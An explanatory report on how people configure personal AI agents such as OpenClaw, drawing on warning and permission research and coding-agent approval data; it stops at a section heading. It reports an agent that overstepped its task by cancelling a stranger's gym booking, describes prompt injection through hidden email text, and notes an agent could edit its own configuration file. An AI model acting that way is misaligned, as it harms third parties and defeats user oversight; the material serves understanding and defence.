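# How ordinary users configure personal AI agents, and why

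## What a personal AI agent is and what its user must decide

A personal AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts for one person across files, accounts, websites and messages. A chatbot can give advice about an overfull inbox, but an agent with access to the inbox can sort it, answer people and delete messages it classifies as junk. The agent's user, meaning the person who installs it, configures it and gives it tasks, must therefore decide what it may access or change and when it must stop and ask, which chatbot users rarely have to do.

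OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is the most widely used open-source agent of this kind. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented one, takes requests through ordinary chat apps, and is free apart from the language model's fees. Users of commercial agents face most of the same decisions, or the company makes them on the users' behalf.

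### From a message to an action

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, one gateway maintains all the chat connections, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage. When a user writes, for example, "move Thursday's dentist appointment to next week", the gateway matches the message to a conversation. It then sends a language model the message, the earlier conversation, some memory files, and descriptions of the tools the model can call. The model, which usually runs on a company's servers, responds with either text or a tool call, a structured request such as "read the calendar for Thursday". The gateway carries out the request and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model makes no more tool calls, and the gateway sends the reply through the chat app.

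An AI agent acts by calling tools. OpenClaw's tools can read and write files, browse the web, send messages and run any command the computer accepts. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, describe the tool layer as the place where a reasoning error, or an instruction that someone else has planted, becomes an action on a real system.

Memory and a heartbeat also set an agent apart from a chatbot with buttons. The memory is a set of plain text files on disk. According to *Agents Unleashed*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, USER.md describes the user, SOUL.md holds rules for the agent's behaviour, and both the user and the agent can edit these files. The heartbeat is a timer that starts the agent without any message, so the agent can do some of its work while its user is asleep. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, by the software engineer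 U-Zyn Chua, gives the usual interval as thirty minutes.

### One set-up, decision by decision

Ruth is an invented piano teacher who wants help with bookings, reminders and unpaid invoices. She has never used a command line. She copies one line of text from the OpenClaw website, and a guided set-up begins. According to tbreak, since version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, the installer has looked for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an access key or a local model already on the computer, and has left much of the other configuration for a later chat with the assistant. So Ruth may be talking to her agent before she has decided anything about its limits. Chua liked the guided set-up but warned that it covers the bare minimum and that the real work starts afterwards. Wherever Ruth makes no choice, the agent uses a preset setting, called the default.

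If the user chooses a model that runs on a company's servers, her messages go there, and so may the files and emails the agent opens.

Ruth must also decide which machine to run the agent on. On her everyday laptop, the agent has the rights of the account that installed it, so it can open every file she can, including the stored keys and login tokens of other programs. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, therefore recommends a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine. Many hobbyists had the same idea in early 2026, and Mac Mini computers sold out. A second machine protects the files on the first, but it doesn't protect an account that Ruth signs into on both.

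Ruth must next decide which Google account the agent will use. She could sign it into her own, or open a new one for it and share only the teaching calendar. IMDA recommends the second option, with identities used only by the agent. Using her own account would make the agent more useful but expose far more, because her mailbox receives the password-reset links for nearly everything else she uses.

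For each account, Ruth must also decide which tools the agent gets, and the combination matters more than any single tool. Suppose she lets it both read and send mail. A stranger emails to ask about lessons and adds, in white letters on a white background, that the assistant handling the inbox should forward the ten latest invoices to a given address. Ruth never sees that line, but the model receives it as text alongside her own requests and may carry it out. This is called prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly obeys text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. If the agent could only read mail, the stranger would have no obvious way to get the invoices. Keeping strangers out of the chat does not solve the problem, because the attack can arrive in anything the agent reads, as OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains.

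An agent can cause harm without an attacker. Ruth asks the agent to clean up her downloads folder, and it deletes the only signed copy of her studio lease because nobody has opened the file for two years. She asked for the clean-up, but the agent misjudged which files it could delete. Overreach is a different failure, in which the agent does more than the user asked. TechSpot recounted that in August 2026 an Australian man had asked his agent to book him into a morning session at the gym. The agent found that the booking website did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person at the head of the waiting list, and the cancellation went through. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes the agent's report to its user: "you've moved from #4 to #3 already".

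Ruth might also want her pupils' parents to rebook lessons directly with the agent. OpenClaw can require a pairing code from unknown senders, accept messages only from people on a list, or accept them from anyone. Anyone whose messages are accepted can have the agent use the same tools as Ruth can, unless she sets up a separate agent with fewer tools. A parent who asks which other families are behind with their fees may well get an answer. According to OpenClaw's security guide, most failures are of this simple kind, in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

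A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives the agent new instructions or abilities. One for chasing unpaid invoices would suit Ruth, and she could look for it on ClawHub, the public directory. According to IMDA, the security firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills there by 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. Some were disguised as video downloaders and installed software that steals data from Apple computers. IMDA advises users to prefer skills with open source code and a known publisher, and to look through the code before installing, though this last check requires being able to read code.

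She must decide, too, whether the agent has to ask first. A permission prompt is a request, shown while the agent works, to approve or refuse one action. It could have saved the lease. But attention to a message declines when people see it again and again (habituation, familiar from browser warnings), and a user who faces a great many prompts may come to approve them without examining them, which is approval fatigue. A prompt that the heartbeat sets off at three in the morning finds nobody to answer it. The alternatives all move the decision elsewhere:

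- An allow rule is a stored setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt, for instance all reading of the calendar.
- A standing rule is a decision in advance, either allow, ask or never, for a whole category such as payments.
- Automatic review gives the decision to a second model, which allows or blocks each action in place of the user.
- Bypass mode switches off all permission prompts.

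The last decision is whether to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. In OpenClaw the user has to turn this on. A sandbox that excludes the downloads folder would keep the agent from deleting the lease, but also from tidying the folder. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that the maintainers received complaints from users about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace. A sandbox would also not have stopped the agent from sending out the invoices if it could still read and send Ruth's mail.

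### Limits in software and limits in words

Ruth will probably try to restrain her agent as she would a human helper, by telling it what not to do. She can easily type "Never write to a parent without showing me first", and the agent can save it in a memory file. Experienced users do the same. Brandon Gell, chief operating officer of the newsletter company Every, told his agent not to let him impulse-buy on Amazon, according to Every's *OpenClaw* (2026).

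A sentence of this kind is sent to the model as text, along with the rest of its input. The model usually follows it, but nothing in the software forces it to, and IMDA warns that such rules may be bypassed or "forgotten". A tool policy, by contrast, is a setting that the gateway checks before it carries out a call. If the policy denies the mail tool, no mail goes out, whatever the model has read or concluded. The unofficial guide claw-stack makes the same distinction between AGENTS.md, a file of behavioural rules that the agent should follow, and the tool policy, which the gateway enforces. The two can look alike to somebody setting up an agent by chat, because both begin with a request and may end with a friendly confirmation.

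Limits that depend on the model are less weak than they used to be. OpenClaw cites a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. An attack counted as a success only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user, so the figures leave out harm done in the open. OpenClaw also cites success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them. A 0.5% success rate is low for a single email but less reassuring for an inbox that anyone can write to, because it may receive many attacks.

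Enforced limits also have weaknesses. One is that they are coarse. Ruth can deny the agent the mail tool, but no simple switch lets it discuss fees with each family while stopping it from discussing one family's fees with another, so she has to put that rule in a written instruction. Another is that the agent may be able to change the settings that impose the limits. OpenClaw's built-in tool for changing settings can't alter the rules on command approval, but an agent that runs commands outside a sandbox has the same rights over Ruth's files as she does, so it could edit the configuration file directly. This is presumably why IMDA wants the most critical safeguards on a separate layer that the agent can neither reach nor modify.

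### Who the users are, and how many

OpenClaw's users fall roughly into three groups, though nobody seems to have counted them. Hobbyists buy a separate computer and enjoy tinkering. A middle group, as Chua describes it, has the technical skill to install the program but not to manage it. He thinks this group drives most of the enthusiasm, and that security incidents happen when people can do the first but not the second. The third group is newcomers like Ruth. The OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that has looked after the project since July 2026, says millions of people are building software with it, many of whom had never written code before. That claim is promotional, but other evidence also suggests that OpenClaw attracts newcomers. More than 500 subscribers followed Every's live set-up session in early 2026, and one maintainer told GitHub that a good proportion of the accepted first-time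 code contributions came from non-developers.

The total number of users is also hard to count. On GitHub, where its code is hosted, OpenClaw had more than 200,000 stars in early March 2026 and about 388,000 by 26 August, along with 81,000 forks, or copies of the code. Stars are bookmarks, and many people who give one never install anything. The OpenClaw Foundation reported 4.5 million "new claws" a week in July 2026 without defining a claw. If each were a new person, OpenClaw would have been gaining about nine times as many users a week as Meta's agent Muse gained in its first week. Muse, available in the United States as an app and through WhatsApp, drew over 500,000 users in the week after its launch on 8 September 2026, and more than 250,000 used it daily, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), a digest of a report in The Decoder.

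The figure more likely refers to installations, which are a poor measure of how many people use a tool, because a single automated system can download a package thousands of times. Amplifying's *npm downloads*, which tracks coding agents, shows that daily installs of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for one week in May 2026, then fell straight back. By the time of the 2.0 release, Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* treated OpenClaw as a tool that many had already forgotten. Many people have tried OpenClaw, but none of these figures show how many still run it every week.

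Muse's SOUL.md file is nearly identical to OpenClaw's, and Meta has acknowledged OpenClaw's influence. Plain-text behavioural rules are therefore now part of a mass-market product, whose users may never have heard of a configuration file.

### Four kinds of evidence about users' choices

What people like Ruth decide, and why, has to come from somewhere, and each kind of evidence has its own blind spot.

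Product logs are a company's records of what people did in its software. They cover real work with real stakes, sometimes across millions of actions. A log can show that someone approved a command after two seconds, but not whether she read it or what she thought she was approving. OpenClaw stores its session transcripts on the user's own disk, so the large logs come from other companies' products. These are mostly coding agents, and their users are mostly developers.

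Configuration files that users have published on sites such as GitHub show which settings they chose for agents like OpenClaw. But if a file has no line about sandboxing, its owner may have considered it and accepted the default, or may not know that sandboxes exist. OpenClaw also lets an authorised user change the command settings for a single session, and these changes aren't saved in the file. People who publish their configurations are comfortable with code, so they don't represent users like Ruth well.

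Forum posts contain the reasons that logs and files lack. People explain why they handed over their email, what frightened them and what they changed afterwards. But enthusiasts and victims post more than the contented majority, so the share of posts that mention a fear is a poor measure of how many users have it. Stories about agents need extra caution because many of the more sensational ones were stunts, according to Every, and some users have their agents write posts for them.

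Only experiments can show with much confidence that a design causes a choice. Researchers randomly assign people to one of two versions of a permission screen and compare what they do. However, the participants are often students or paid testers using an invented mailbox that contains nothing they care about losing. They also use it for only an hour, while habits may take weeks to form. The difference in approval rates between two designs probably carries over to real use better than the rates themselves.

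## How people responded to browser warnings and phone permissions, 2006 to 2024

Ordinary people were making security decisions in browsers and on phones long before they had agents to configure, and in the mid-2000s most researchers thought they made them badly. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes some of the experiments behind that view. In 2006 Dhamija and others asked 22 people to tell real websites from fakes. The last site set off a warning about its certificate, which a website uses to prove its identity to the browser. Fifteen of the 22 quickly clicked through without reading the warning, and only one could later say what it had said. All of them had known that they should be looking for signs of danger.

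Later work has been kinder to users and harder on the people who design warnings.

### Warnings that interrupt

Phishing is the use of a fake website, usually reached through a fake email, to collect passwords or card details. By 2007 Firefox and Internet Explorer both had warnings against it, and Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, tested how well those warnings worked. They recruited sixty people in Pittsburgh, with an average age of 28, for what they called a study of online shopping. Participants used their own email accounts and credit cards to buy a box of paper clips from Amazon and some cheap electronics on eBay. After each purchase, the experimenter sent the participant a fake message in the retailer's name threatening to cancel the order unless they followed a link, and then asked them to check that the order had gone through. All but two people followed at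 least one link.

Their browsers then responded differently. Firefox dimmed the fake page and put a dialog box over it. Internet Explorer replaced the page with a full-screen warning that recommended closing it. Ten participants instead saw Internet Explorer's milder warning for sites that only looked suspicious, a small box with no recommendation and no choice to make. Ten more used older browsers and saw no warning.

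None of the 20 Firefox users gave their details to a fake site, but nine of the 20 people given Internet Explorer's full-screen warning did. So did nine of the ten people given the small warning box, the same proportion as among people given no warning. The box could take five seconds to appear, and anyone who was already typing dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten missed it at least once.

Half the people shown the full-screen warning thought they had seen it before, and many had probably seen something very like it, since Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired certificates. "Oh, I always ignore those", one participant said. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it through and more likely to ignore it. Two others didn't read it either, but came to no harm. They kept closing the window and clicking the link in the email again, and after four or five tries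 decided that the website was broken. Egelman and colleagues concluded that a warning should fail safely, so that someone who reads none of it still ends up with the safer outcome.

Understanding was poor even among people who left the fake sites. About a third of them believed that their orders would be cancelled. They had accepted that the website was dangerous but still thought the email was genuine.

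The study's design contributed a good deal to the 90% figure, because the fake email arrived minutes after a real purchase from the same company. The team also grouped people by the browser they already used, so some of the gap between Firefox and Internet Explorer may come from differences between their users. But the groups spent similar hours online, and the two groups with interrupting warnings had equal numbers of novices. Differences between the browsers' users are a harder way to explain the advantage of interrupting people, since it also appears when only Internet Explorer users are compared.

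### What people did at home

People behave differently in a laboratory. When Sotirakopoulos and others repeated an earlier experiment on certificate warnings, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and others, 53% of all participants clicked through a certificate warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

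Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by counting real decisions. In the spring and early summer of 2013, they recorded 25.4 million warnings using usage statistics that Firefox and Chrome collect from people who agree to share them. The table shows the percentage of warnings that users clicked through.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
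| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser can't confirm the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Even by the worst of the malware and phishing figures, users turned back more than three times in four, far more often than the saying about dancing pigs suggests. These warnings were also reliable, because Google's list of dangerous sites, which both browsers used, contained almost no false alarms. Certificate warnings are much less reliable, because a browser usually can't tell an attacker posing as a website from a real website whose server is set up wrongly, and the second case is common. Earlier researchers had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites set off a false warning.

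Several things probably contributed to Chrome's high click-through rate of 70.2%. Chrome did not let users click through at all on certain sensitive sites, such as PayPal and Twitter, so its figures left out the cases in which people are presumably most careful. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers. Firefox also saved a user's exception, whereas Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. If someone meets two faulty sites, leaves the first for good and visits the second nine times, she clicks through one of two warnings in Firefox but nine of ten in Chrome, although she makes the same two decisions in both. A raw approval rate can therefore depend as much on how often the software repeats a question as on how carefully people answer it.

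The number of clicks mattered less than the designers had expected. Firefox users had to click three times to get past a certificate warning, but 84% of those who made the first two clicks also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once to proceed and then click through the remaining steps.

In Chrome, 47% of users who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. The most common error, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, made up 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings. Users clicked through it more often than the rarer expired-certificate error (81.8% against 57.4%), and faster. Akhawe and Felt interpreted this as fatigue. Users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened the technical details.

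Technical skill did not seem to make people more careful. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no protection against phishing. People using experimental versions of the browsers also tended to click through more often, though not for every type of warning. Akhawe and Felt used both groups as proxies for skilled users but did not measure anyone's skill. In an earlier laboratory study, however, Egelman and colleagues also found that Internet Explorer users with more technical experience were more likely to ignore the warnings. Early adopters of OpenClaw resemble these groups more than they resemble the average browser user.

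### Safer behaviour without better understanding

Google staff then tried to fix the Chrome warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues wrote that they wanted people to understand the threat, or at least to stay away from the site.

The old browser warning was a paragraph about certificates and "security credentials", written at roughly an eleventh-grade reading level. The new one had the heading "Your connection is not private" and a single sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details. The old page gave the two choices equal prominence, while the new one had a bright blue button that led back to safety and a plain grey link to continue that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, meaning that even users who read nothing can see the recommended choice.

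For a month in the summer of 2014, Google showed users of Chrome's pre-release editions randomly chosen versions of the warning, each more than 4,000 times. People heeded 30.9% of warnings with the old text and old layout, 32.1% with the new text in the old layout, and 58.3% with the new text in the new layout. Nearly all the gain came from the layout. When Google gave the new warning to everyone, the share heeded rose from 37% to 62% among users who shared statistics, across tens of millions of warnings. It was still 61% several months later, so the rise was not just due to novelty.

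The new warning text hardly improved comprehension. In short online surveys with 7,537 responses in all, the team asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers: malware, or a hacker reading the email. After seeing the new text, 49.2% chose the correct answer, a hacker reading the email, compared with 37.7% for the old text. Guessing would have produced about 50%. When asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning at a bank's website, most people chose "all of the above", which included films they had watched, and only 18% chose bank statements under either wording.

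A better layout can nearly double the share of warnings that people heed while leaving them about as confused as before. That counts as success only if the designer knows which choice is right. Leaving the site is at least the cautious response to a certificate warning, though Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings reflected real attacks or how many people switched browsers out of frustration. The approach is harder to apply to an agent that asks whether to delete a file, because the designer doesn't know whether the user wants it deleted.

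### What repetition does to attention

Egelman's participants blamed habit for ignoring warnings, and click times in Chrome also suggested habit, but neither shows what happens in the brain when a person sees the same warning again. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), based mainly at Brigham Young University, studied this with brain scanners in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. They found that activity in the areas that process images fell sharply when a warning appeared for the second time, and kept falling after that. They also tested polymorphic warnings, which look different each time, for instance by changing colour or moving. The response to these fell more slowly, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked mouse movements.

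A single session can't show whether attention recovers overnight, so in 2017 Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people on five consecutive days for *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*. Fifteen people in their late teens and twenties completed the scans, seeing some warnings four times a day while a camera followed their eyes. Attention only partly recovered overnight. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Here too, changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. But participants only rated how serious each warning was, without having to approve anything or risk a loss.

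The group then studied the same question on people's own phones. For three weeks, 102 university students downloaded and ranked apps from a store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each download, the store showed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and had confirmed with a quiz that they knew the list. The students saw only about five permission screens each weekday. At the start, they refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, students whose screens always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose screens kept changing refused 76%.

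This is about the best available evidence that habituation changes what people do as well as where they look. The students had agreed to follow the rule and could have lost course credit by breaking it. Yet after three weeks of seeing a handful of screens a day, about two in five of those who would have refused at first no longer did so. Refusals also fell in the group whose screens changed, but by less.

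Habituation to one message can also spread to another. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues paid 600 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, workers had to click through a small box showing their score. Half saw a security message after the first picture, and the other half saw it after dismissing fourteen score boxes. The second group paid less attention to the message and was more likely to click through it, although no one had seen it earlier in the task. The effect was stronger when the message looked more like the score box. To test whether fatigue explained the result, the researchers showed some workers a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning, and concluded from their responses that it did not.

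The task lasted five minutes and put the workers under time pressure, so its results alone might not generalize far. A follow-up of the same name, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment, and again finds that the habit carries over from notifications to warnings. It also finds that designers can reduce the effect by making warnings look different from everyday notifications or by requiring a different kind of response. Because the process is unconscious, people may be affected even if they can tell a warning from a notification when asked, so advice to "read each prompt carefully" seems rather weak.

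### The case for ignoring warnings

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued in the 2009 paper *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Following the advice takes time and effort every day, while the attack it prevents is rare and may cost the victim little, since banks often cover the loss. Herley calculated that if every American internet user spent a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, the value of their time would be about a hundred times all the losses from phishing. Practically all the certificate errors that users met also appeared to be false alarms, so on this view a person who clicks through a warning in a second and a half has correctly learned that it is probably false.

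In everyday use, Herley's argument and the habituation account both predict that people will heed a warning less if they see it a hundred times and nothing bad follows. They may have stopped noticing it, as the habituation account holds, or reasonably concluded that they can ignore it, as Herley argues. Changing the warning's appearance should help if people have stopped noticing it, even when the risk stays the same, but should have no effect if they are weighing costs and benefits. In that case, they should respond when the share of false alarms changes or when checking takes less effort.

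The app-store experiment comes close to a test of the first prediction. Both groups of students faced the same forbidden permissions and the same penalty, and only the look of the screens differed, yet refusals ended up 21 points apart. Herley's argument does not easily explain that gap. It could still explain some of the decline in both groups, because students who installed a forbidden app suffered no noticeable harm. The new Chrome warning supports the same conclusion less strongly, because hiding the link to continue also made the warning slightly more work to ignore.

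Other findings support Herley's argument. People heeded malware and phishing warnings, which were nearly always right, far more often than certificate warnings, which were often wrong. In the surveys by Felt and colleagues, people also rated an attack as more likely when the warning appeared while paying bills online than while watching films. They were right, because a bank is less likely than a film site to have set up its certificate badly. These findings don't prove that people weigh costs and benefits each time, because the types of warning also looked different.

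A clean test would vary the share of false alarms and the appearance of the warning separately, over several weeks, with people who face the consequences of their own mistakes. Browser logs can't replace such a test, because they don't record which warnings were about real attacks.

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning. Users had many reasons for heeding or ignoring it, which depended on the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. The answers probably understate habituation, because people often don't notice their own inattention. Even so, it seems likely that people ignore some warnings out of habit and others deliberately, and that the same person often does both. Fewer and more distinctive warnings would address habituation,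 but deliberate refusal calls for more accurate ones. Making a warning more striking when it is usually wrong would only waste more of people's time.

### Phone permissions, from lists to requests

A browser warning alerts the user to a possible immediate problem, while a phone permission gives an app access to something, such as the camera or contacts, for as long as the app stays installed. Early versions of Android listed all of an app's permissions before installation, and the user could either accept them all or go without the app.

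In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and others tested whether people used these lists, with an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. The list also appeared at a bad time, after people had chosen the app and wanted to start using it.

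Apple's phones already asked for some kinds of access during use, and Android began doing so with version 6 in late 2015. An app now had to ask for the microphone, for example, when it first needed it, and the user could refuse and still keep the app. The timing at least helped explain the request, since someone who has just pressed the button to record a voice message can guess why the app needs the microphone.

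But a choice made at first use may not suit later uses. Just before Android began asking for permission at first use, Primal Wijesekera and others gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and logged 27 million data points on when apps accessed protected data. In interviews afterwards, at least 80% of participants said they would have blocked at least one access, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of those they were asked about. Their answers depended a lot on what they had been doing at the time. The researchers drew on the idea of contextual integrity, that a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the situation in which people shared it. For example, someone following directions expects a map app to read the phone's location, but may not expect it to do so overnight. A single stored answer covers both situations, so Apple in 2019 and Google in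 2020 added the option of allowing access once.

In 2021, Weicheng Cao and others reported on how 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions responded to permission requests that appeared while they were using apps. For 30 days, a research app on their phones recorded what they granted and refused, and sometimes asked them why. People who had not expected a request were more than twice as likely to refuse it as people who had. The refusal rate was roughly half as high when the app making the request explained it.

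Expectation thus seems to matter on phones in much the way Wijesekera's interviews suggested. Explanations may increase agreement because good ones help people recognise a reasonable request, or because any explanation reassures them. Developers who explain their requests may also make apps that people trust more for other reasons, although the effect remained after the team applied statistical controls. An agent can write a fluent explanation for any request, including one that an attacker has planted, so it matters a great deal whether people respond to the content of an explanation or just to its presence.

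### Reminders, quieter requests and ticked boxes

Several teams have changed what people do without changing the wording of the question. In a 2015 field study, Hazim Almuhimedi and others gave 23 participants a tool for managing their apps' permissions. After a week, the researchers began sending them messages about how often apps had used their data. The paper's title quotes one of these messages, "Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!" After the reminders, 95% of participants reviewed their permissions and 58% restricted some of them further. Participants had had the tool all week, but the reminders gave them information they could not have seen for themselves, at a time when they weren't busy with something else. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants, and the study was too short to show whether people would become habituated to the reminders as well.

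Google found that requests to send notifications made up 74% of all permission requests in Chrome, and that users granted only 10% of them on computers and 21% on Android phones. To interrupt people less, Chrome began in February 2020 to replace the pop-up with a small icon for users who habitually refused and on sites where most visitors refused. Igor Bilogrevic and colleagues at Google compared the two designs across more than 40 million users. The icon cut unnecessary actions by up to 30% and lowered the rate of grants by less than 5%, so most of the interruptions had evidently served no purpose. The method works because ignoring a notification request does little harm, which is not true of ignoring an agent that has stopped halfway through a booking to wait for an answer.

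Defaults had the largest effect. Websites in Europe must generally ask before they track visitors with cookies, small files that identify a browser, and most ask with a banner. In 2019 Christine Utz and others reported experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They varied the banner's position, the number of choices and whether the boxes started out ticked. Visitors accepted more tracking when they had only a yes-or-no choice than when they had to choose by category or company, and a pre-ticked box or a highlighted button made a large difference. The team estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies if websites left the boxes unticked and asked about each purpose separately.

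These were real visitors who did not know they were in an experiment, so the result should apply well to other decisions that people see as an obstacle. It is weak evidence of what people want, because someone who leaves a box as they found it, whether ticked or empty, has not meaningfully agreed to tracking or decided against it.

### Why phone permissions fit agents badly

Developers of agents have partly adopted the permission system that phones use, but Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* why neither of the two phone designs transfers well. A list of permissions at installation works only if the developer knows in advance what the app will need. An agent finds this out as it goes, from the user's request and from whatever its tools return. To book a domestic flight, for example, it may need the user's name, date of birth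 and card number, and a badly written or malicious booking tool may also request a passport number, which the flight doesn't require.

Asking for permission during use can handle needs that emerge late, but it works well only when there are few of them. A phone app typically requests a handful of resources, and the user answers once for each. An agent may need several pieces of data for one task and different ones for the next. If it asks about each, the user has to answer many requests and loses much of the benefit of having an agent. Wu and colleagues would rather have software predict the user's answers.

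Agents also differ from phones in what they ask users to approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, point out that the Android research dealt with access to protected resources, whereas a coding agent may ask to run a command it has chosen mid-task. The developer then has to judge what the command will do and whether it belongs to the job. The first question is fairly easy on a phone, since "use the camera" means the same thing in every app, but a command can be new to the developer each time. A harmless command may still be the wrong one for the job. Ruth's agent deleted her studio lease, though deleting almost any other file in the folder would have been fine.

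Two of the older findings seem more worrying for agents than for browsers. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, and many still clicked through in under two seconds, while an agent can produce several prompts in a minute. And if the prompt to list the files in a folder looks the same as the prompt to empty it, *The Fog of Warnings* suggests that the habit people form on the first will carry over to the second. Herley's argument also partly applies to agents, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless, so somebody who approves everything will usually be right and will save a lot of time. But his argument depended on losses being small or borne by a bank, and a bank can't replace a lease that an agent has deleted.

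Wu and colleagues think that one part of the phone model, asking for permission at installation, still suits the step in which a user connects an account to the agent, because there is something specific to approve at that point. Ruth can decide once, in advance, whether the agent may open her Google account. She can't know then which emails it will read there next week or where it will send what it finds, because both depend on messages that have not yet arrived.

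## How developers answer the permission prompts of coding agents, 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence on how people answer permission prompts comes from developers who use coding agents. These agents write, run and test software, and may ask a user to approve dozens or even hundreds of actions a day.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the largest record of how developers answer permission prompts. Its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the user could do on the computer. Claude Code normally asked before doing either until August 2026, when Anthropic made automatic review the default for individual and team subscribers.

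### Approval rates and settings

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, which outline the work before Claude Code starts it.

Many users have also set their agents to prompt them less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

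The 62% includes both developers who silenced a single harmless prompt and developers who never see prompts. The 25% is a share of sessions, so people who open many sessions a day count for more. Even in Claude Code's bypass mode, rules that forbid an action still apply, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains. Anthropic published the usage figures to support a change to its product and said little about how it calculated them.

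In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the approval rate at 93%. Refusals therefore fell from 7% to 3% of prompts in about five months. Users may have grown more fatigued by the prompts, better models may have made fewer unwelcome requests, or the mix of users may have changed as the product grew quickly. It is hard to choose between these explanations without knowing the period and sample behind each figure.

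### Why 97% does not prove inattention

A developer who approves 97% of permission prompts may still be reviewing them carefully. Suppose she sees 1,000 prompts, ten of which ask for something she should refuse. If she judged every prompt correctly, she would approve 99% of them, only one percentage point less than if she approved them all unread. She might also refuse some harmless requests because she wants the job done another way, which would lower her approval rate further. Telling careful users from careless ones requires knowing which prompts they refused.

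Harmful requests seem to be rare. When Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built, a model judged 0.8% of them irreversible. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the automatic reviewer blocked 0.4%. Anthropic counted all of those as false alarms, which assumes the employees' traffic was harmless, so the test isn't independent evidence that it was. Both samples also include actions that would never trigger a prompt, such as reading a file, so the share of risky requests among prompts is probably higher.

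Anthropic planted a dangerous request in a trial with 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it. The trial tested attention more directly, so its result is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% figure.

The rejected plans show at least that users don't accept everything Claude Code proposes. Anthropic infers from the contrast with permission prompts that people scrutinise plans more. That may well be right, but a plan also contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each decision, independently of the others, she would reject 39% of plans that contained sixteen decisions. Users also ordinarily reject a plan to get a better one.

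Developers seem to care most about the direction of the work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. About half stepped in because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can see the direction of the work in a plan, but usually not in a prompt to run one command.

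### How one allow rule can permit almost everything

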